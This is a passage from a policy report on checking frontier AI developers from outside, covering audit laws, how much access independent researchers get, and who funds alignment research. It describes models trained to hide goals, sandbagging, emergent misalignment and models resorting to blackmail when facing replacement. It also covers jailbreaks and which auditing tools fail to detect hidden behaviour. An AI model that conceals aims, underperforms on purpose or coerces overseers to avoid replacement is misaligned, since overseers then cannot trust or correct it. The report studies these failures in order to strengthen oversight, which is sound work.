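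A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and required the lead auditor to sign the results. The developer could restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises.

The Illinois audit falls short of what Brundage and colleagues propose, mainly because it checks companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with undemanding standards could pass easily. Companies may also redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

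Other American laws require less. California and New York both dropped proposed audit requirements, New York after months of negotiation in which industry had a strong influence. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Anthropic also supported it. A draft federal bill would have the government license private organisations to audit developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, after shortening the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

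The European Union concentrates on outside testing. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws cover the first two only partly.

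*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Either a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run them. The government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

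This proposal is more for testing than for a full audit, since it mainly covers models and their security. But it would give outside findings a consequence that neither the accord nor the Illinois law provides.

### Too few auditors

Even a well-written law would need auditors to carry it out. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Demand has grown quickly since then, and six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026. METR and Apollo have already committed staff to Anthropic and OpenAI.

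Probably no single organisation has all the skills a full audit requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in others, such as specialist AI evaluators, accounting and law firms, and security testers. Large accounting firms have many staff who can examine a company's controls, but presumably very few who could tell whether a model is hiding something.

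Many of the people who might be able to audit an AI developer own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other members of the team hold them if they disclosed it. They fear that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. They also hope to train academics, including graduate students, for the work. Liability is another worry, because a small auditor could face a ruinous lawsuit over an unwelcome finding and might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

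A government could employ the auditors itself, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public oversight, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. They also want to avoid giving any one institution all the power over AI.

If one company led alone, the shortage would get worse. Nearly everyone with recent experience building the best models would be a current or former employee of that company, and many of the former employees would still hold its shares. A specialist auditor would also have only one frontier client and could hardly avoid depending on it.

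### Auditing without a standard for alignment

There are no agreed rules for when a model is aligned or how much evidence is enough, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both generally recognised and sufficiently detailed, and that existing regulations contain few substantive requirements. An auditor who uses the developer's own policy instead lets the developer decide what counts as a pass.

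This is a serious objection, but auditors could do a lot before anyone agreed on a definition. Many of the statements that support an alignment claim are ordinary facts about what a company did, such as whether it ran the tests it reports, whether it ran them on the model it released, whether it left out bad results, and whether a manager overruled the safety team. METR's most useful correction in 2025, about pressure on the models' reasoning, concerned a fact of this kind.

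Standards can also develop as auditors gain experience. Brundage and colleagues propose general goals that stay fixed while the methods change with the technology. An independent body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They would model it on the body Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Others have suggested that governments set a maximum level of risk and leave private organisations to work out how to stay below it.

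These replies work well for claims about a company's conduct but much less well for claims about a model's aims. Adopting a detailed alignment standard too early might even do harm, because developers would train models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger. They also describe a problem from finance that they call the expectations gap, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. People could easily take "audited" to mean "aligned". Until the science improves, auditors could honestly certify that the company's evidence appears genuine and complete, but not that the model has no harmful aims.

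### What an audit could take over from a rival

METR's reviews draw on more evidence than a rival can get, and a full audit would draw on more still. An AAL-3 auditor could see every model, the data behind it and the messages in which staff argued about whether it was safe.

Auditors could also use their own methods. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to notice patterns and spread good practices between them. If one developer led alone, auditors would lose this advantage and could not tell whether an odd result was peculiar to that company or typical of all frontier models. Like METR, they would lack a rival's computing power and commercial motive. The risk of losing their accreditation would encourage them to be careful more than it would encourage them to search for problems.

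Whether an audit had any consequences would depend on the law. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version of the bill defined a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year. Even for the smallest of these companies, the higher fine would be about 0.6% of annual revenue, and it would hardly affect a dominant developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments buy only audited systems for sensitive uses such as health and defence. That would put pressure on a company with competitors, but a government that boycotted a dominant developer would have to do without the best models.

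Amodei's proposed power to block a release would be a stronger threat, but the government would still have no fallback if it used that power against the only frontier developer. Unless the power also covered internal use, the company could keep using the blocked model for its own research.

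## How much access do independent researchers need?

Hired testers and auditors mostly test the model a developer assigns them or check what a law or standard requires. Independent researchers choose their own questions, so they may investigate things that neither the developer nor an auditor thought to check.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in a study that first circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to teach GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some arguments that AI should enslave humans. No auditor's checklist would have included this behavior, because nobody knew about it.

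The researchers needed only a service that anyone could pay for to demonstrate the effect, but they could not look inside GPT-4o for the cause. OpenAI's own researchers could, and they later linked the effect to particular features of the model's internal activity.

### From a public interface to the training data

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels by how deeply evaluators can examine a system and its history. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the levels more finely. Both papers are about outside evaluators, but the levels apply equally well to independent researchers.

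| Access | What researchers can do | Alignment questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | Send prompts and read replies | Does the model misbehave in situations we can think of? |
| Extended black-box | Read the raw chain of thought, turn off filters, compare versions from different stages of training | Is the model well behaved, or does a filter hide its behaviour? Does it reason about being in a test? |
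| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word and some internal activity; fine-tune the model on chosen examples | How likely is a rare bad reply? Does the model have a skill or tendency that it normally conceals? |
| White-box | See and alter all internal activity; train the model towards any goal | Does the model internally represent a statement as false while asserting it? |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, methods and internal test results | Did training reward this behaviour? |

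Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a researcher's own examples as grey-box access. The grey-box label makes sense because a researcher can do this kind of fine-tuning without seeing inside the model.

Grey-box access makes rare behavior easier to measure. Suppose a model in some situation writes a particular harmful command once in 100,000 replies. A researcher who can only read replies needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. A researcher who can see the probability of each next word can multiply the probabilities of the words in the command and find out almost immediately how likely it is. This works only for wordings the researcher thinks to check.

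White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, a researcher can collect examples in which the model does not do this, but the next example might be different. With white-box access, the researcher can also train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of examples, but it isn't proof, because the model could store the information in a form the classifier cannot read.

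Structured access began as a way to restrict what people could do with a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own computers and let people use them remotely, so that nobody could get around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering a model. Casper and colleagues wanted to use the same kind of arrangement to let outsiders see more. As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough, because nobody can test all of a model's possible inputs, and auditors find only the failures that their own prompts trigger.

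*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out two advantages of black-box tests: they show how a system behaves in practice, and they work regardless of its internal design. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

By 2026 some hired evaluators had much more access, including those embedded at Anthropic. But Charnock and colleagues found that access was inconsistent, and that evaluators often got days instead of weeks. Most independent researchers still have the access described in the top row of the table.

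### Four teams and a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiment on access, an auditing game. The researchers gave a model the hidden aim of giving answers that reward models would score highly, even when users would not want them. Reward models are the automated graders used in training.

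They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for acting on most of the biases. It began to act on the remaining ones too, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

Four teams who knew nothing of this had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often name.

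This is weaker evidence for deep access than it looks. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so nobody can tell from the result which mattered more. The data probably helped a lot, because it included documents about the biases that the model exploited. Training data would probably not describe a flaw that arose by accident.

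### Later tests with planted flaws

An experiment with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses each time.

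The investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and all three were black-box, meaning they needed no view of the model's internals. One made the model continue an answer that the investigator had begun, another made it write the user's next message, and the third made it continue plain text outside any conversation. A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. However, these tools bypass the normal chat format, and a developer's public service does not have to allow that.

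White-box tools did worse overall. One was meant to push the model's internal activity towards honesty, but it made the model report faults it did not have. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. For one group of models biased against AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

One planted behaviour is particularly relevant when a developer checks its own work. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and found the bias.

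Deep access is of little use to someone who can't interpret what it reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better with the same white-box tools, so these results may understate how useful the tools are.

Human experts have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which had been trained to deliberately underperform on certain tests. The team spent 160 person-hours using prompts and some white-box methods, and classified one model correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

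The team then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the team still found it hard to tell the two kinds apart. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they cannot tell whether a model is doing it.

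More recent work also favours fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method of fine-tuning a model on one small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even when the researchers did not know the triggers and the examples did not closely resemble the behaviours. Nobody has yet compared the method thoroughly with others.

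If a developer gave independent researchers only one kind of access beyond its public service, fine-tuning would probably be the best choice. Researchers have used it to discover emergent misalignment and to undo sandbagging, and a company can offer it without handing over the model.

### What a planted flaw can show

With a planted flaw, researchers know the right answer and can measure how often a method misses it. Such measurements can lower confidence in a clean result. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the tools. Suppose that a method finds a real flaw that often and never raises a false alarm, and that before the test there is a 10% chance that a model has the flaw. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls only to

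(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

It is much harder to estimate how often the same method would miss a natural flaw. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, fairly recognisable part of a model, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually through training. But Taylor and colleagues note that their models may have been harder to catch in one respect, because the models had learned directly to underperform and did not need to plan it in written reasoning that an investigator could read.

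Another limitation, which matters especially for independent research, is that people can only plant flaws they have already thought of. Experiments with planted flaws therefore cannot measure how well researchers would find something like emergent misalignment before anyone had imagined it.

### What researchers can get in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes, but these mainly give researchers a discount on the public service. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants normally get $1,000 of credit for the company's standard models, but no unreleased models and no fine-tuning. The programme covers only safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority, so the company has some influence over which questions outsiders can afford to study. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications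 in a week and gives no reasons for rejections.

Participants must also obey Anthropic's usage policy. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with an attack has to send it the kind of request an attacker would send, and may face the same penalties. Anthropic makes two exceptions. It pays for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) through a bug bounty. Researchers who already work closely with an employee can also apply for an exemption through that person, but the company's harshest critics are unlikely to have such a collaborator.

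OpenAI also offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year on any public model. It invites interpretability research, including work on how its models function internally, although the credits do not give access to a model's internals. Applicants must belong to an academic or research organisation, or to a non-profit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anyone who loses an account because of safety research can appeal through the help centre.

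Google has helped outside researchers more by publishing models. Its Gemma models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and Google has also released sparse autoencoders for studying them. Researchers can examine Gemma as closely as they like, but they cannot do the same with Gemini, Google's leading model.

A $1,000 grant would have covered less than nine cents for each of the 11,648 investigations that AuditBench required. Companies are more generous to scientists who use AI for other research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme is part of a $250 million initiative. The programme might speed up biology or physics considerably, but it is not designed to help anyone check ChatGPT.

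Few academics could pay for such work themselves. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. Hatheway argues that researchers who depend on corporate partnerships for computing end up asking different questions. If one company led alone, all researchers who wanted to study the best model would depend on that company.

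### Protection for research in good faith

A researcher who breaks a company's terms can lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and some terms of service still prohibited safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish research done in good faith.

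*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical one, which would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. The paper argued that a company should not be the only judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own definitions. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

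*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal by recommending standard forms for reporting flaws, programmes that reward a wide range of reports and protect the people who submit them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system is useful because a flaw in one company's model often affects others too. If a single developer made every frontier model, it would receive most of the reports, so sending them to someone else as well would be even more important.

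Computer security already offers a partial model for this. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop seeking criminal charges against people who test computer security in good faith, as CyberScoop recounts. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for companies, introduced a similar framework for AI in January. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if someone else sues. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a client but lists no company that has adopted the framework.

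A safe harbour cannot help researchers who don't know that a company is restricting them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker help with frontier AI development (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The restriction targeted people building models, not people studying Fable, but the two groups overlap because alignment researchers also train models. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the ability, was sandbagging or had been deliberately restricted by Anthropic.

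After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. It now openly passes these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This openness protects the accuracy of research, but researchers still cannot investigate some questions about Fable. Lambert argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and non-profit researchers should get access without these safeguards. Lambert accepts that a company may want to know who these users are, but sees this as a reason to check their identity, not to exclude them.

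### Open-weight stand-ins and released tools

Researchers who cannot see inside a leading model can study an open-weight one instead. Sheshadri and colleagues did most of their work on Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, and Taylor and colleagues built their underperforming models from it too. Some results carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model. Researchers have also reproduced emergent misalignment in small open models, so people outside OpenAI can now study its causes.

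A weaker model becomes less useful as a stand-in for the leader's model as the leader pulls ahead. It may be unable to recognise a test or carry out a long deception, so researchers cannot use it to study how a stronger model does these things. The leader's training methods may also be secret and very different from those used to train the stand-in. Hossain and colleagues found that small open models make quite different mistakes from leading ones. That helps when a small model is used as a checker, but a stand-in needs to have the same faults as the model it replaces.

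Developers have also released some of their testing tools. Anthropic's Petri is an AI agent that turns short instructions into long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Bloom, a related tool, builds tests for a behaviour the user describes. These tools let a small group run tests that would once have needed a large team.

But if everyone uses the same tool with its standard settings, they will all test similar situations. Most of Petri's standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. In AuditBench, the investigator did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries of Petri's conversations (30.9% against 35.5% with chat alone). With the summaries, it found that the model gave in to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, apparently because it followed Petri's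 leads and explored less by itself.

### Access without leaks

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that researchers could leak a model's weights or the methods behind it. Even limited access can reveal more than a company intends. At the last step of a typical language model, a list of h internal numbers, x, becomes a list of scores, y, one for each word in the vocabulary:

y = Wx

Here W is a table of weights with h columns, and every list of scores y is a combination of those columns. A researcher who collects more than h lists can work out h, a measure of the model's size, by counting how many of the lists are independent. If the researcher can also see the internal numbers x, h independent pairs of x and y are enough to calculate W. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection.

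Fine-tuning access carries a different risk, because a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's safeguards. A developer that allowed it would have to check who the researchers were and keep the altered models under its own control.

To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run their analyses on the developer's computers and receive the results but cannot copy the weights. Researchers could first work freely on a mock version of the model, then submit the finished experiment to run on the real one. For more sensitive work, they could come to the company's premises, as auditors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on a similar principle.

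Charnock and colleagues point out that secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where two parties can combine secrets without revealing them to each other, still require everyone to be online at the same time. They also think such tools must become more efficient for very large computations. In the meantime, legal agreements, activity logs and temporary accounts could prevent many leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

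Developers could also limit who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to AI should narrow as capability increases, with frontier systems open only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. That is a sensible rule for general use, but it would make the most important model the hardest to study unless the vetted organisations included independent researchers. A developer that did the vetting itself could also leave out its critics so, as in the 2024 argument about good faith, the company should not be the only judge.

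### What researchers add to the other checks

Supplying different methods is the one of a rival's six functions that independent researchers perform best. Many small groups, each following its own idea, will probably try more approaches than one testing company or audit firm. Independent researchers also have a motive to find faults, because a surprising failure makes a better paper than a clean result, and a university researcher does not need the developer as a client. That motive weakens if the researcher needs the developer's credits for the next project.

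Independent researchers have much less combined skill and resources than a rival developer. Some are excellent scientists, but like METR they can't repeat a frontier training run. They also have the least access to evidence of the outside checkers discussed so far. Widening their access would be cheaper for the developer than creating a rival. It could offer fine-tuning to vetted researchers and let a smaller number study the model's internals and training data.

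Outside research can have serious consequences when a government acts on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply working attack code. An emergency export directive followed, which led Anthropic to shut off the model in June 2026. Amazon has far more influence than a university group, and the finding concerned misuse, which is easier to demonstrate than a hidden aim. The shutdown also interrupted everyone else's research on the model, and if one company led alone, researchers would have no comparable model to study during a shutdown.

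## Can a developer usefully fund research that challenges its own approach?

If red teams, auditors or independent researchers discover that the leader's alignment method is flawed, somebody will need another method. A developer can keep alternatives in development by paying outsiders to work on approaches unlike its own. Of the arrangements considered here, this one most directly addresses the need for a fallback, which a rival would otherwise provide.

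An alternative research method would be a slower fallback than a rival's model. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, GPT-5.5 was already on sale. Somebody would first have to train a model using the alternative method, which could take months. Having the method ready would still be much better than starting to look for one after the leader's has failed.

A grant only helps in this way if the research would still matter if the funder's main method failed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly calls for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods do not scale. Research on better ways to train the leader's graders may be excellent, but it would probably fail along with the method it improves.

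Suppose the leader's method has failed, and ten outside projects each have an independent 10% chance of producing one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If five of the ten are extensions of the failed method and fail with it, the chance drops to 41%. If all ten are, there is no fallback. (The 10% is invented, and real projects share assumptions, so the true chances would be lower than this calculation suggests.)

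### Where the money has gone

| Programme | Date | Money | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund | From late 2023 | Over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | An outside administrator at first; the developers' own forum has managed the fund since 2025 |
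| Alignment Project | 2025–2026 | £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI | The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with expert reviewers |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | From early 2025 | $3,850 a week for each fellow, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience grants | 2026 | Over $130 million across four areas | The foundation's board |

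When OpenAI launched its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, it admitted that its main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, might not work on AI far more capable than people. It offered laboratories, non-profits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each. But it gave preference to subjects that its own Superalignment team was pursuing, such as using weak models to supervise stronger ones, so it was looking for a successor to its current method mostly among ideas it already favored. It did welcome people who had never worked on alignment, some of whom may have brought different assumptions.

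The AI Safety Fund was narrower. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would pay only for research on deployed versions of leading models, which rules out anyone who wants to build a different kind of system. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 later grants totaling more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, most concern tests for misuse in biology or hacking, and none would develop a new way to align a model. Apollo's grant does concern alignment, but it is for monitors that detect scheming in models that have already been trained.

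The Alignment Project has done the most for rival methods. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. OpenAI says its money did not influence selection and only let the project fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. At the average grant size, OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

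UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects in detail, and only one plainly competes with the leading companies' methods. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A team at Stanford is working on a training procedure with more predictable results, which the leading developers could adopt. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems, however they were trained. Grants normally do not exceed £1 million, so LawZero's is probably no more than about 4% of the fund. Some of the other 57 projects may also compete with the developers' methods, but UK AISI does not classify them this way in its announcement.

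Fellowships keep outside researchers closer to the company. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's programme, in which Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas and fellows spend four months on one that fits the company's priorities. At current rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, more than three times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. Over 35% of past fellows then joined Anthropic full-time, which helps the company recruit but takes people out of the independent field.

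Anthropic's fellows have published findings that are unwelcome to any developer. In one project, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in simulated offices when they faced replacement. Another project found that a model can pass misalignment to a second model through apparently unrelated data, even after strict filtering, if both started from the same base model. These results expose problems with existing methods but do not provide alternatives.

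The fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April likewise pairs outsiders with company mentors, and gives them no access to internal systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for outside research, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026), though much of it is not specifically about alignment.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could soon outspend all of these. In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning superhuman AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants covering biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the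 safety of AI models, but he gives no figure for model safety alone.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, its model safety money will fund independent testing and industry standards as well as basic research. Staff will recommend grants and the foundation's board will decide. This is the largest of these programmes, but it is among the least independent of the company whose methods it might challenge, because Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and OpenAI's.

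### Whether sponsors shape findings

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for research about its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The data on harmful effects were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

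Reviewers could not have caught this by looking for sloppy methods. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies on standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments or whether they left out outcomes. The sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their results, but only six papers had looked at that.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors, so the results can't be explained by companies sponsoring trials of better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to settle anything about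 Effexor, but the pattern held across Oostrom's data. A tendency to publish only good results explained much of the pattern, while differences in trial design did not explain it.

Nobody can calculate a similar figure for alignment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that medical researchers usually declare their funding and run trials similar enough to compare. Alignment has no such collection of trials and no agreed measure of success.

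The comparison is closest when someone tests the leader's method directly against a rival's, because the leader then has the same interest Wyeth had. It is much weaker for theoretical work, since who paid for a mathematical proof doesn't affect whether it is correct. A sponsor of theoretical work has more influence over which questions people study than over the answers, and the medical figures do not measure that influence.

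### Ways to protect dissent

Having several funders may help. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials that industry funded jointly with others. Companies may prefer to pay alone for trials they expect to succeed, so shared funding might not have caused the difference.

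A developer could also pay an endowment in advance, so that it cannot cut off researchers whose results it dislikes. Even well-supported programmes are fragile without one. In February 2026, UK AISI promised to open another round of the Alignment Project that summer, but by August *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. There is no sign that a donor objected, but a team that had planned its next two years around that round would have had to look for other funding.

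The endowment should not consist of the developer's shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. If a research fund held the developer's shares, its grantees would reduce their own budget whenever their findings alarmed investors.

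Outsiders should choose the projects a developer funds, as in a recent mathematics program. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million to help mathematicians examine results produced by AI, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). The companies provide models and computing power, but the foundation distributes the money, partly through an open call, so the companies help pay for scrutiny of their own models' work without picking who does it.

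Outside selectors can have conflicts of interest too. Bengio is one of the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction, according to UK AISI, and his organisation received a grant. Nothing suggests he judged its application. But alignment is a small field, and a fund would need a firm rule that nobody helps to decide on a colleague's proposal.

Researchers need guaranteed computing power as much as guaranteed money. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. Outsiders with a rival method would have even less influence over how the company allocated its computing power, so they would need a contract and a way to check the records.

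The last protection is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. In one example, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before neuroscientists recorded the brain activity of 256 volunteers. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. Writing down the test in advance also makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials beforehand may overcome the bias in drug research.

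This method would have suited the dispute between OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt over GPT-6 Astra's clean record on planted targets. The two sides could have asked a third party to write 500 new scenarios and agreed, for example, that fewer than 5 attacks would support OpenAI, more than 25 would support Greenblatt, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

They would also have needed to agree on the instructions. In UK AISI's version of the test, a clearer ban on internet access cut bad runs from 60 to 2, so under those thresholds either side could have claimed to be right by choosing the wording that favored it after seeing the results.

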